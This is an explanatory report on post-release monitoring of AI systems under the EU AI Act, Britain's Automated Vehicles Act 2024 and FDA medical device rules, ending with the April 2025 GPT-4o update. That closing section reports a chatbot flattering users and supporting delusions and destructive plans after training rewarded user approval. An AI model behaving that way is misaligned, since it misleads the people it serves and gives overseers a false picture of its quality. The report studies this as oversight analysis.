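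Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because nobody decided to change the purpose. There may also be no conformity assessment to compare the agent's current behaviour against, since its developer never released it as a high-risk system. The manager's company seems better placed to monitor the agent day to day, since it decides which files the agent can open, but it could hardly assess the underlying model.

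A broad rule would cause problems too. In another CERRE case, university teachers use a general-purpose system to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. If that use made the system high-risk, the university might take on all of a provider's duties for a model it cannot inspect.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) extend the high-risk rules to connected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. That would help classify the shift-filling agent, but classifying it does not settle who has to monitor it. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

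### What the authorities can see

This supervision works only if authorities learn about problems, and they depend heavily on firms for that. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several organisations told EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The letter is about the most advanced general-purpose models, but the objection also applies to hiring tools. This is because a provider keeps its monitoring plan in its own technical documentation and has no general duty under Article 72 to send its monitoring results to the authority.

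Incident reports are better suited to accidents than to gradual shifts in behaviour. The definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so it can cover discrimination. But suppose a hiring tool shortlists 20% of women before it is retrained and 17% afterwards. Out of 1,000 women, 30 fewer reach an interview, and none of those 30 can tell that the tool made the difference. The reporting deadline runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, and that may never happen if neither compares the figures.

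Authorities also have other sources of information. Anybody can complain to them under Article 85. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, update the assessment if relevant elements change, and notify the authority of the results. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. However, the duty mainly covers public services, credit and some kinds of insurance, so an ordinary retailer using a hiring tool would not have to carry out an assessment.

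National equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents too. Under the Omnibus they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from the firm. They keep any powers they have under other laws to approach firms directly. A single channel may save firms from duplicate requests, but it makes equality bodies more dependent on an authority that may have few staff.

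The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, rather than national authorities, exclusive responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Medical devices and police systems are among the exceptions. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask it to investigate. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will, and a developer could release several new versions of the system in that time.

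### Suing a state that supervises badly

If a country's authority never checks anything, the European Commission can bring infringement proceedings before the CJEU. A state that ignores the resulting judgment may have to pay a fine. One overlooked hiring tool would hardly justify such a case, but in a 2005 ruling on illegal waste tips in Ireland, the CJEU accepted that individual incidents can together prove a general and persistent failure. In December 2016, the Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Britain and several other countries over how they had dealt with cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. But the Commission chooses its cases, and people harmed by an AI system cannot force it to bring one.

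An individual who wants compensation from a state for breaching an EU rule must show that the rule was meant to give rights to individuals, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it directly caused the loss. *Peter Paul* (C-222/02, 2004) shows how hard the first condition can be to meet. Peter Paul and two other savers lost money when a German bank collapsed, and they blamed poor supervision. German law ruled out their claim because it provided that the banking authority acted only in the public interest. They argued that EU banking directives nevertheless gave them a right to proper supervision. The CJEU accepted that the directives imposed supervisory duties and aimed, among other things, to protect depositors, but it held that this did not entitle depositors to compensation when supervision failed.

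A rejected job applicant would probably face the same obstacle. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, but it does not state that authorities owe supervision to particular people. The applicant could try to distinguish *Peter Paul* by arguing that a separate EU scheme guaranteed part of the depositors' savings, whereas the AI Act offers no compensation scheme. That argument looks weaker since 2022, when the CJEU held that a Paris resident who blamed his illness on illegally polluted air had no right under EU law to damages from the state. The EU later included a right to compensation in its 2024 directive on air quality, but it has not created one for AI.

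A court order requiring the authority to act may be easier to obtain than compensation. In *Craeynest* (2019), residents of Brussels complained that the authorities had put air monitoring stations in the wrong places, and the CJEU held that national courts must be able to check the locations against the directive's criteria. So individuals can sometimes enforce a state's duty to monitor. But the air quality rules were fairly precise, whereas "an adequate scale" gives a judge little to apply.

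Article 79 offers a firmer basis, because the authority must evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. If a trade union supplied good evidence that a tool was rejecting older applicants, the authority would find it hard to justify doing nothing. It is less certain that the union could take the authority to court. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a right to a judicial remedy against the supervisory authority, but the final Act omits it and only requires authorities to take complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures. Complainants will therefore have to rely on national administrative law, at least until the CJEU rules on what the Act guarantees.

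### The timetable in December 2026

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The main dates for monitoring are now:

- **2 September 2027:** deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans
- **2 December 2027:** high-risk rules start for Annex III uses, such as hiring and public benefits
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk rules start for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices
- **2 August 2030:** deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

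Articles 72, 73, 74 and 79 are in a different chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2026. But the monitoring and reporting duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply, so in practice the duties will start with the rest of the high-risk rules. Authorities can already use Article 79 against AI systems in general, for example over practices that the Act prohibits.

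The EU postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then, those bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The template for monitoring plans will be weaker and arrive later than first planned. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, to give providers more flexibility. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, places the guidance in September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin. Flexibility makes sense for systems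 as different as a hiring tool and a hospital ward alarm, but without a required list, an authority will find it harder to reject a plan that never compares results between groups.

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but there is no deadline for them. The Omnibus set dates for other guidance but not for this. In June 2026, CERRE described the guidelines as still to come. Until they appear, vendors planning for 2027 have to decide for themselves how much retraining their initial assessment should cover.

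These guidelines may also affect which existing systems the Act covers. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. According to the Act's preamble, this test is equivalent in substance to the one for a substantial modification. The vendor can keep selling new copies of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030, but systems for private employers keep it. Drift is not a change of design, so a hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could become steadily less fair for years without the AI Act requiring its vendor or the employer to monitor it.

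## Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain: a statute that puts the duty on a minister

The EU's AI Act lets national authorities decide how many products to check. The British Parliament set a much more specific duty for self-driving vehicles in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, passed that May. Section 38 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to monitor how these vehicles perform on the road and to report every year.

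The Act covers vehicles that can drive themselves without a person watching the road and ready to intervene. The minister may authorise one only if it can travel "safely and legally" in specified places and conditions, for example on motorways in daylight. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer or software developer, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass this test. The minister must assess how all authorised vehicles are performing.

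### What section 38 requires

The minister must set up arrangements to monitor and assess the "general performance" of authorised vehicles in public places, including how far that performance is consistent with a published statement of safety principles. The minister must publish the conclusions as soon as practicable after each 12-month reporting period.

The minister's duty, unlike the duty to evaluate a suspect system under the AI Act, does not depend on a complaint, an accident or a software update. It can therefore cover drift, for instance if a city repaints its junctions and cars trained on the old markings begin to misread the new ones.

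However, the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contrast general performance with the performance of individual vehicles. Suppose ten firms each run a tenth of the fleet, with equal crash rates, and a bad update doubles the rate for one of them. Total crashes rise by only 10%, which could easily be due to chance. The minister may break the figures down by firm or software version, but section 38 does not require it. The minister must publish conclusions but does not have to publish the data, so a very short report might be enough.

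### What a court could review

A minister who made no arrangements would clearly be in breach. But the duty requires only arrangements that the minister "considers effective and proportionate". A court would ask whether the minister really held that view and whether a reasonable minister could have held it, but it would not decide for itself whether the arrangements were effective.

English courts can still review decisions made under such wording. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, a statute let the education secretary give directions to a council if "satisfied" that it was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock said that a court should ask whether the minister had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. By that standard, a transport secretary who never asked whether the chosen arrangements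 could detect a large rise in crashes might well lose. One who took statistical advice and then chose the cheaper of two workable schemes would probably win, particularly since "proportionate" suggests that the minister may consider cost.

The other parts of section 38 do not contain the word "considers", so a court could more easily find a breach if the minister never compared the vehicles' performance with the safety principles, or published no report. The equality duty that South Wales Police breached also binds ministers, so the minister would have to consider whether the arrangements could show, for example, that vehicles were worse at detecting wheelchair users than other pedestrians.

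Someone hurt in a crash would struggle to win damages from the minister for poor monitoring, because section 38 does not expressly give individuals a right to damages and English courts rarely infer one from a general regulatory duty. Claiming from an insurer would be easier. The barrister Scarlett Milligan (2024) explains in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that an earlier statute makes insurers directly liable for accidents that automated vehicles cause while driving themselves. A road safety charity would be more likely than a crash victim to challenge the monitoring itself.

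### Incidents, data and suspension

Section 39 requires the minister to have arrangements that they consider effective and proportionate for identifying relevant incidents, enquiring into their causes and deciding whether to use enforcement powers. An incident is relevant if it gives grounds for enquiring whether those powers are available. They become available after a single "traffic infraction", meaning anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were driving. Running a red light on an empty street would therefore count as a relevant incident.

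The minister can order the responsible firm to take corrective action, make amends to other road users or pay a penalty. The minister can also suspend an authorisation without the firm's agreement after an infraction, after a breach of the authorisation requirements, or if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test everywhere it is supposed to. The minister can suspend on suspicion alone while making enquiries. Milligan notes that the firm would ordinarily have a chance to respond first, but the minister can act immediately if the matter is too urgent to wait. All these powers are optional, so a minister who finds a serious problem must decide whether to act but has no express duty to suspend.

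Most of the evidence will come from the firms. The minister can require regular data sharing as a condition of authorisation, and can issue notices demanding information for certain investigative purposes. Section 22 allows the minister to reuse information obtained through notices for general monitoring, although that is not itself a listed purpose. One purpose that is listed, assessing whether a vehicle still passes the self-driving test, seems wide enough to cover most questions about performance anyway.

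Firms have strong reasons to answer honestly. Withholding or falsifying safety information can lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. The minister can also require police forces and local authorities to report incidents. These reports would provide some evidence independent of the firms, but only about incidents these bodies learn of in their normal work. Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

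Outsiders may struggle to check the minister's conclusions. Section 42 makes it an offence to disclose, without legal authority, information from firms. A provision that permits disclosure does not normally cover information whose release is likely to harm commercial interests, unless the person disclosing it reasonably considers the disclosure necessary for the provision's purpose.

### What is in force

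In mid-2026 the official text still marked Part 1, which contains all the sections described so far, as prospective (not yet in force). The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from late July, gives 9 September as the closing date for the consultation on those principles. The monitoring duty is therefore very unlikely to apply in December 2026. Even once section 38 is in force, the first reporting period will begin only in the month when the first authorisation takes effect. If that were October 2027, the period would run until the end of September 2028, and the report would appear later.

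Other parts of the Act took effect sooner. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software since 1 January 2026. A permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services followed on 15 May. A week later the government opened applications for a pilot scheme, and Simmons & Simmons expected the first passenger services before the end of the year.

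Section 38 applies only to authorised vehicles, so it will not cover these pilots if they run before the authorisation scheme exists. The government intends to use the pilots to gather evidence, and Part 5 of the Act, which governs the permits, has its own rules on collecting and sharing information. But passengers may ride in self-driving taxis well before any minister has a statutory duty to assess the fleet's performance.

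### Safety principles without a number

The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated Vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles, including that vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards, behave predictably, interact safely with vulnerable road users and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The Act requires the principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The department chose not to set the standard higher, arguing that it is already stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

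The short part on data and monitoring covers the department's 2025 question about which metrics it should use under section 38. Respondents discussed leading metrics, which give early warning, lagging metrics such as crash counts, and ways to collect, audit and publish the data. The department promises to consider their comments as it develops a monitoring framework, but it does not choose any metrics, thresholds or sources. The draft statement mainly repeats section 38, but adds that monitoring will assess whether the vehicles are as safe as careful and competent drivers, and whether British roads are safer than they would be without the vehicles.

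Some respondents had suggested a numerical standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against this for several reasons:

- Early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results.
- Safety varies between types of road, so it is hard to find a fair benchmark.
- Problems at some police forces have made local collision records less reliable.
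- Nobody knows a vehicle's collision record at the time of authorisation.

The last reason is a good one for leaving a number out of the authorisation test, but it matters much less for monitoring, because an annual report covers what has already happened.

Without numbers, a critic will find it hard to show that the minister's conclusion is wrong. Two people could watch the same car and disagree about whether it behaves "in a predictable manner". The department also assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible, but checking it requires figures on what happens on the road. The monitoring framework could still set thresholds for investigation in advance, much as Caputo proposes for American agencies.

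The principles also omit software updates and learning from incidents. The department considered both but concluded that conditions attached to each authorisation could deal with them. Those conditions are a sensible place for detailed rules on updates, but as a result the compulsory comparison with the principles will not directly cover how well firms manage updates.

### Why crash counts are not enough

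The department's worry about small numbers is justified, as an invented example shows. Suppose serious crashes occur once per 10 million miles and the fleet drives 20 million miles a year, so that two are expected. If crashes happen independently, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With m crashes expected, the probability of exactly k is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 2, an alarm set at five or more crashes a year will sound falsely in about 5% of years. If a software change doubles the true rate, so that m = 4, the probability of five or more is only about 37%, and the alarm will miss the change in most years. On average it would take nearly three years to sound, during which the fleet would have about 11 serious crashes.

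Lowering the threshold would catch more doublings but also cause more false alarms. An alarm set at four crashes would catch the doubling in about 57% of years but sound falsely in about 14%. A larger fleet would help much more. At 200 million miles a year, 20 crashes are expected, and an alarm set at 28 would catch a doubling about 98% of the time, still with about 5% false alarms. But the fleet will be smallest in its first years, when regulators know least about it.

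Updates make the problem worse. If the 20-million-mile fleet received new software every month, each version would drive only about 1.7 million miles. Three versions that each doubled the risk would be expected to have only one serious crash between them, so crash counts could not show which version was at fault. A welfare office that scores thousands of requests a week has far more outcomes to compare.

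This is why regulators also watch more frequent events, such as near misses and breaches of traffic rules. Suppose the fleet brakes sharply to avoid a collision once per 100,000 miles, or 200 times a year. A threshold of 224 a year would trigger a false alarm in about 5% of years and detect a 25% increase about 95% of the time.

Near misses may not track crashes. After an update, a car might brake sharply less often because it anticipates hazards better, or because it no longer detects some of them. A firm could also tune its software to improve whichever figure the regulator monitors. Near misses are therefore most useful as a reason to investigate, while the crash record slowly shows whether they were a good guide. Sections 38 and 39 allow for both kinds of evidence but do not specify which events the minister should count.

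### The United Nations regulation

International rules may provide some of this data. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved a regulation on automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). As of December 2026, it is not yet binding. Under a notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the treaty's parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as legally adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

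Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. They will also need a safety management system that includes monitoring vehicles in service. They must report "critical and significant occurrences" and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's summary of the draft rules, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The British government plans to check vehicles against the regulation during type approval, the technical approval that comes before authorisation. Manufacturers' reports could then help the minister carry out the duty under section 38.

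The drafters have left some difficult questions for later. In May 2026 their list of future work included "system updates and thresholds" and the practical side of in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. In October the European Commission suggested amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such failures are a particular risk when every car runs the same software, because one faulty update can reach them all at once.

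It is unclear whether the regulation will let vehicles learn in use. The Department for Transport's account of it does not mention the subject. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, outlines a parallel draft for countries that belong to a different vehicle treaty and does not mention it either. Even if the regulation allows learning in use, the required safety case would be an obstacle, because the manufacturer would have to show that future versions would be safe. Medical device regulators deal with a similar problem by approving some changes in advance.

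The British Act's rules on authorising a whole type of vehicle make some forms of online learning difficult, though the Act does not expressly forbid it. The minister must describe the type in a way intended to ensure that one assessment applies equally to every vehicle in it. If each car learned separately from its own journeys, a car driven in Cornwall and one driven in Glasgow might soon handle the same roundabout differently, and the assessment might no longer fit either. A firm could avoid this by retraining one shared model and sending the same version to every car, though it would still have to ensure that the new version passed the self-driving test.

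## Medical devices: agreed change plans and what regulators see afterwards

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices makers may sell, including much of the AI software that helps to diagnose or monitor patients. A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application. That would be slow for a maker that wants to retrain its model regularly, so in December 2022 Congress gave a firm legal basis to an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later carry them out without applying again.

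The provision, section 360e-4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, covers all kinds of devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice on AI, and the agency reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. Plans are optional. In a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), staff explained that a maker without a plan can still change its device by filing new applications where necessary.

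### What goes into a plan

A plan begins by describing the changes. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should state how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will do so, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect new data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, test it against limits set in advance and release the update. The third, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and the combined effect of all the changes.

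Changes suitable for an agreed plan include retraining on newer data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more models of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. FDA is also willing to consider changes that software makes automatically, including through online learning, and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. It may accept a device that adapts separately to each hospital, whereas the British rules on authorising types of vehicle make such separate adaptation difficult.

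A new use generally needs a new application. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker has an agreed plan to run its skin-lesion software on more smartphones, provided their cameras are good enough. The plan does not let the maker add a thermographic camera or sell a version directly to patients. A maker may also need approval for a planned change if it does not follow the protocol, for instance if it uses a different method to establish the correct diagnosis. If it sells the changed device without that approval, FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

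### An alarm goes through a retraining cycle

Another FDA example is an intensive-care alarm that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure to detect when a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants fewer false alarms without missing many more patients. FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original version detects 90% of deteriorations and produces six false alarms per patient per week. The plan allows yearly retraining if false alarms fall significantly and the test rules out a detection rate more than three percentage points below the original.

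The maker collects new recordings, sets some aside for testing and retrains the model on the rest. In 1,000 test cases the new version detects 89% of deteriorations. The margin of error on the difference is 1.4 points, so the true loss is probably no more than 2.4 points. False alarms fall to four a week. The new version passes, so the maker updates the instructions, informs the hospitals and installs it. If it had detected only 87%, it would have failed, and the maker would have had to record the failure and keep the old version. FDA recommends that every plan include a commitment to do this when a new version fails.

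A rollback rule returns hospitals to an earlier version if the new one performs badly after installation. FDA asks makers whether they will have such a rule but does not tell them to adopt one. Suppose a hospital with 40 deteriorations a month agrees to roll back if the alarm misses nine or more. If the alarm still detects 89% of deteriorations, the hospital will roll back needlessly in about 3% of months. If detection has fallen to 80%, the hospital has only about a 41% chance of catching the problem in a given month. If five such hospitals pooled their results and rolled back at 31 or more misses out of 200, they would catch the same fall about 95% of the time, with a similar rate of needless rollbacks.

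Rollback works best when the update caused the problem. If the patients have changed instead, the old version may be no better.

### A real update with generous limits

Fibresolve, software from IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe an update the company made under its agreed change plan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If these are missing, the software reverts to version 1, which needs only the scan.

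The update had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80% of other patients (its specificity). The test also had to rule out a fall of more than ten percentage points in either measure. Among 300 patients, the update detected three more of the 83 with the disease, raising sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6%. It correctly cleared three more of the other 217, raising specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. These gains are too small to show that the update is better, but the results did rule out a fall of more than ten points.

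A drop of ten points is large for a test that detects 41% of cases. An update that lowered sensitivity to 32% could still pass in a large enough study, even though it would miss more than a fifth of the patients version 1 had found. IMVARIA did compare the new version with the one FDA had authorised. FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, and CERRE suggests much the same for systems under the AI Act.

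The patient data were from 2005 to 2018. Testing two versions on the same fixed set of patients is a fair way to compare them, but it cannot show whether either works as well on patients in 2026. A change plan mainly controls what the maker does to the software, so it will not necessarily detect drift.

### Few devices learn in use

The FDA's list of AI devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Probably very few of them continue to learn while in use. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper proposing a system for governing medical AI after release, describes marketed devices as "generally locked", so that any later change goes through controlled testing.

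The number of change plans gives a rough upper limit on how many devices keep changing themselves significantly, because such a device would otherwise need repeated applications. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. A separate study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but in both, at least five in six devices had no plan. Having a plan also does not mean that a device learns by itself. Fibresolve has one, but its maker updates the device in versions.

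### What adverse event reports can reveal

The FDA's main source of information about harm from marketed devices is a database of adverse event reports called MAUDE. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices.

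Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for most of the reports. That does not show they were dangerous, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and their makers may have reported problems more diligently. Two other reports concerned a patient-monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts, a potentially fatal fault.

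The reports were often incomplete. None gave the location of the event, about a third gave no date, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices overall. Some classifications were also misleading. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device had not caused either death.

The main problem, which better forms would not solve, is that each report describes a single case. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk. Babic and colleagues conclude that this kind of fault can be found only by comparing predictions with outcomes across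 many patients. Adverse event reports therefore cannot reliably reveal drift or a difference in error rates between groups. Doctors may also ignore a tool that has stopped being useful without reporting it.

They propose that makers update FDA every three months on the device's performance, significant changes to its training data, and changes in where and on whom hospitals use it. This would be a clear improvement, although they acknowledge that patients can change without the maker knowing.

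### The sepsis model and hospital evidence

Hospitals can make the comparison that individual reports lack. The best-known example involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was developed by Epic, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Chance would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the test found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

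The study is now too old to be much evidence about Epic's current products. It also isn't evidence of drift, because it did not show that the model had once worked better at Michigan. But the same hospital had experienced drift. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that it switched the model off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising spurious alerts.

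In a 2025 study of Toronto hospitals, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues tested a way to notice such changes earlier. Their method compares incoming patient data with older data, so it can detect a shift before outcomes are known. Using it to decide when to retrain a model that predicts deaths in hospital improved the model's predictions during the pandemic. The study used past records, so it does not show that hospitals routinely monitor in this way.

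A national survey suggests that many American hospitals do not check predictive models on their own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of hospitals used such models in 2023. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had checked for bias. A hospital that had checked once might not have repeated the check.

### Should hospitals and makers do the detecting?

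There is a good case for leaving detection to hospitals and makers. A hospital knows its patients' outcomes and can find out quickly that a laboratory has changed a test or that a new clinic is sending it older patients. It can also switch a model off the same day, as Michigan's hospital did. The maker may see similar complaints from several hospitals. FDA could hardly monitor 1,614 products in thousands of hospitals itself, and trying would require a lot of sensitive patient data.

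But the alarm example shows that one hospital may have too few cases to notice a substantial decline. Pooling data across hospitals would help, but hospitals have little reason to organise this for a product they only bought, and the maker may not want to publish the results. Outcomes can also mislead, because a correct warning can look false if a nurse responds in time to stop the patient deteriorating. A decline is even harder to detect when several systems are linked in a chain, as in CERRE's hospital example.

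Hospitals should probably collect the evidence, and makers should combine it. The arguments for collecting evidence locally are much weaker as arguments against a regulator requiring the combined figures. With those figures, the FDA could see that a device's error rate had doubled across 20 hospitals without needing every patient's record.

### The 2025 consultation and the European approach

FDA has recognised the gap and, in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), asked which performance measures people use in real clinics, where they get the data, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. It wanted evidence about methods already in large-scale use. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. FDA said the request was for discussion only and did not propose any policy.

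A separate draft guidance from 2025 went a little further. According to *FDA Perspective*, a presentation by an agency official (Guerrieri, 2025), it recommends but does not require that makers have a plan for monitoring performance after release. In October 2026, ten months after the consultation closed, *AEGIS* still found that existing frameworks offered no systematic response when an algorithm's performance drifted, and that gradual decline did not count as a reportable event.

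The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter in one respect, because it requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of even non-serious incidents if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. This could reveal a trend that no single report shows, but only if people notice the incidents.

The EU is following the United States on planned changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) explains that the reform would add change plans to device law. The AI Act already has a similar exception for planned changes. At present, the cost of new assessments often leads makers to sell fixed models. The plans would help only with changes a maker can anticipate when it applies. Britain's device regulator agreed principles for such plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023, according to *Governing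 medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### What FDA must do and what it may do

The FDA's clearest duties come before release. It can authorise a device and its change plan together only after finding that the device meets the legal standard, including with each planned change. For the riskiest devices, it must also refuse approval if the maker's production methods break the quality rules.

After that, most of FDA's powers are optional. Under the U.S. Code, FDA "may" require a plan to include performance limits and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. It may also start proceedings to ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk, and may order makers of certain higher-risk devices to carry out surveillance after release. FDA must inspect makers' establishments on a schedule based on risk. These inspections can expose poor record-keeping, but inspectors are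 not required to measure a model's accuracy. The law on change plans also removes one opportunity for review, because FDA cannot demand a new application for a change that follows an authorised plan.

Courts treat what an agency must do differently from what it may do. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injections, a purpose it had not approved. The US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), by contrast, the court allowed a claim against the government by the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the law required. The law does not require FDA to obtain specific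 figures on a sepsis model's performance after release, so a patient harmed by a model that had drifted would not have a similar argument.

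## General-purpose models: updates that changed behaviour overnight

Unlike the maker of a medical device, the company behind a general-purpose chatbot can usually make significant changes to it without a regulator's approval. In 2025 OpenAI and xAI each released a change that made a chatbot behave very differently from the day before, and each withdrew it within a week.

### GPT-4o, 24 to 29 April 2025

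GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that OpenAI began replacing the model with an updated version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company expected a subtle change and did not announce the update.

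Over the next few days users complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it had even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI's staff agreed that something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the flattery by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. On Tuesday chief executive Sam Altman said free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

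The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

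OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals, but an invented example shows how such a change can alter which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 0.9 − 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the frank answer when w is below 0.375, so raising w from 0.35 to 0.40 makes it favour the flattering one, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

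OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and the company went ahead because of the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was a particularly weak check here because the training had just rewarded the model for winning it.

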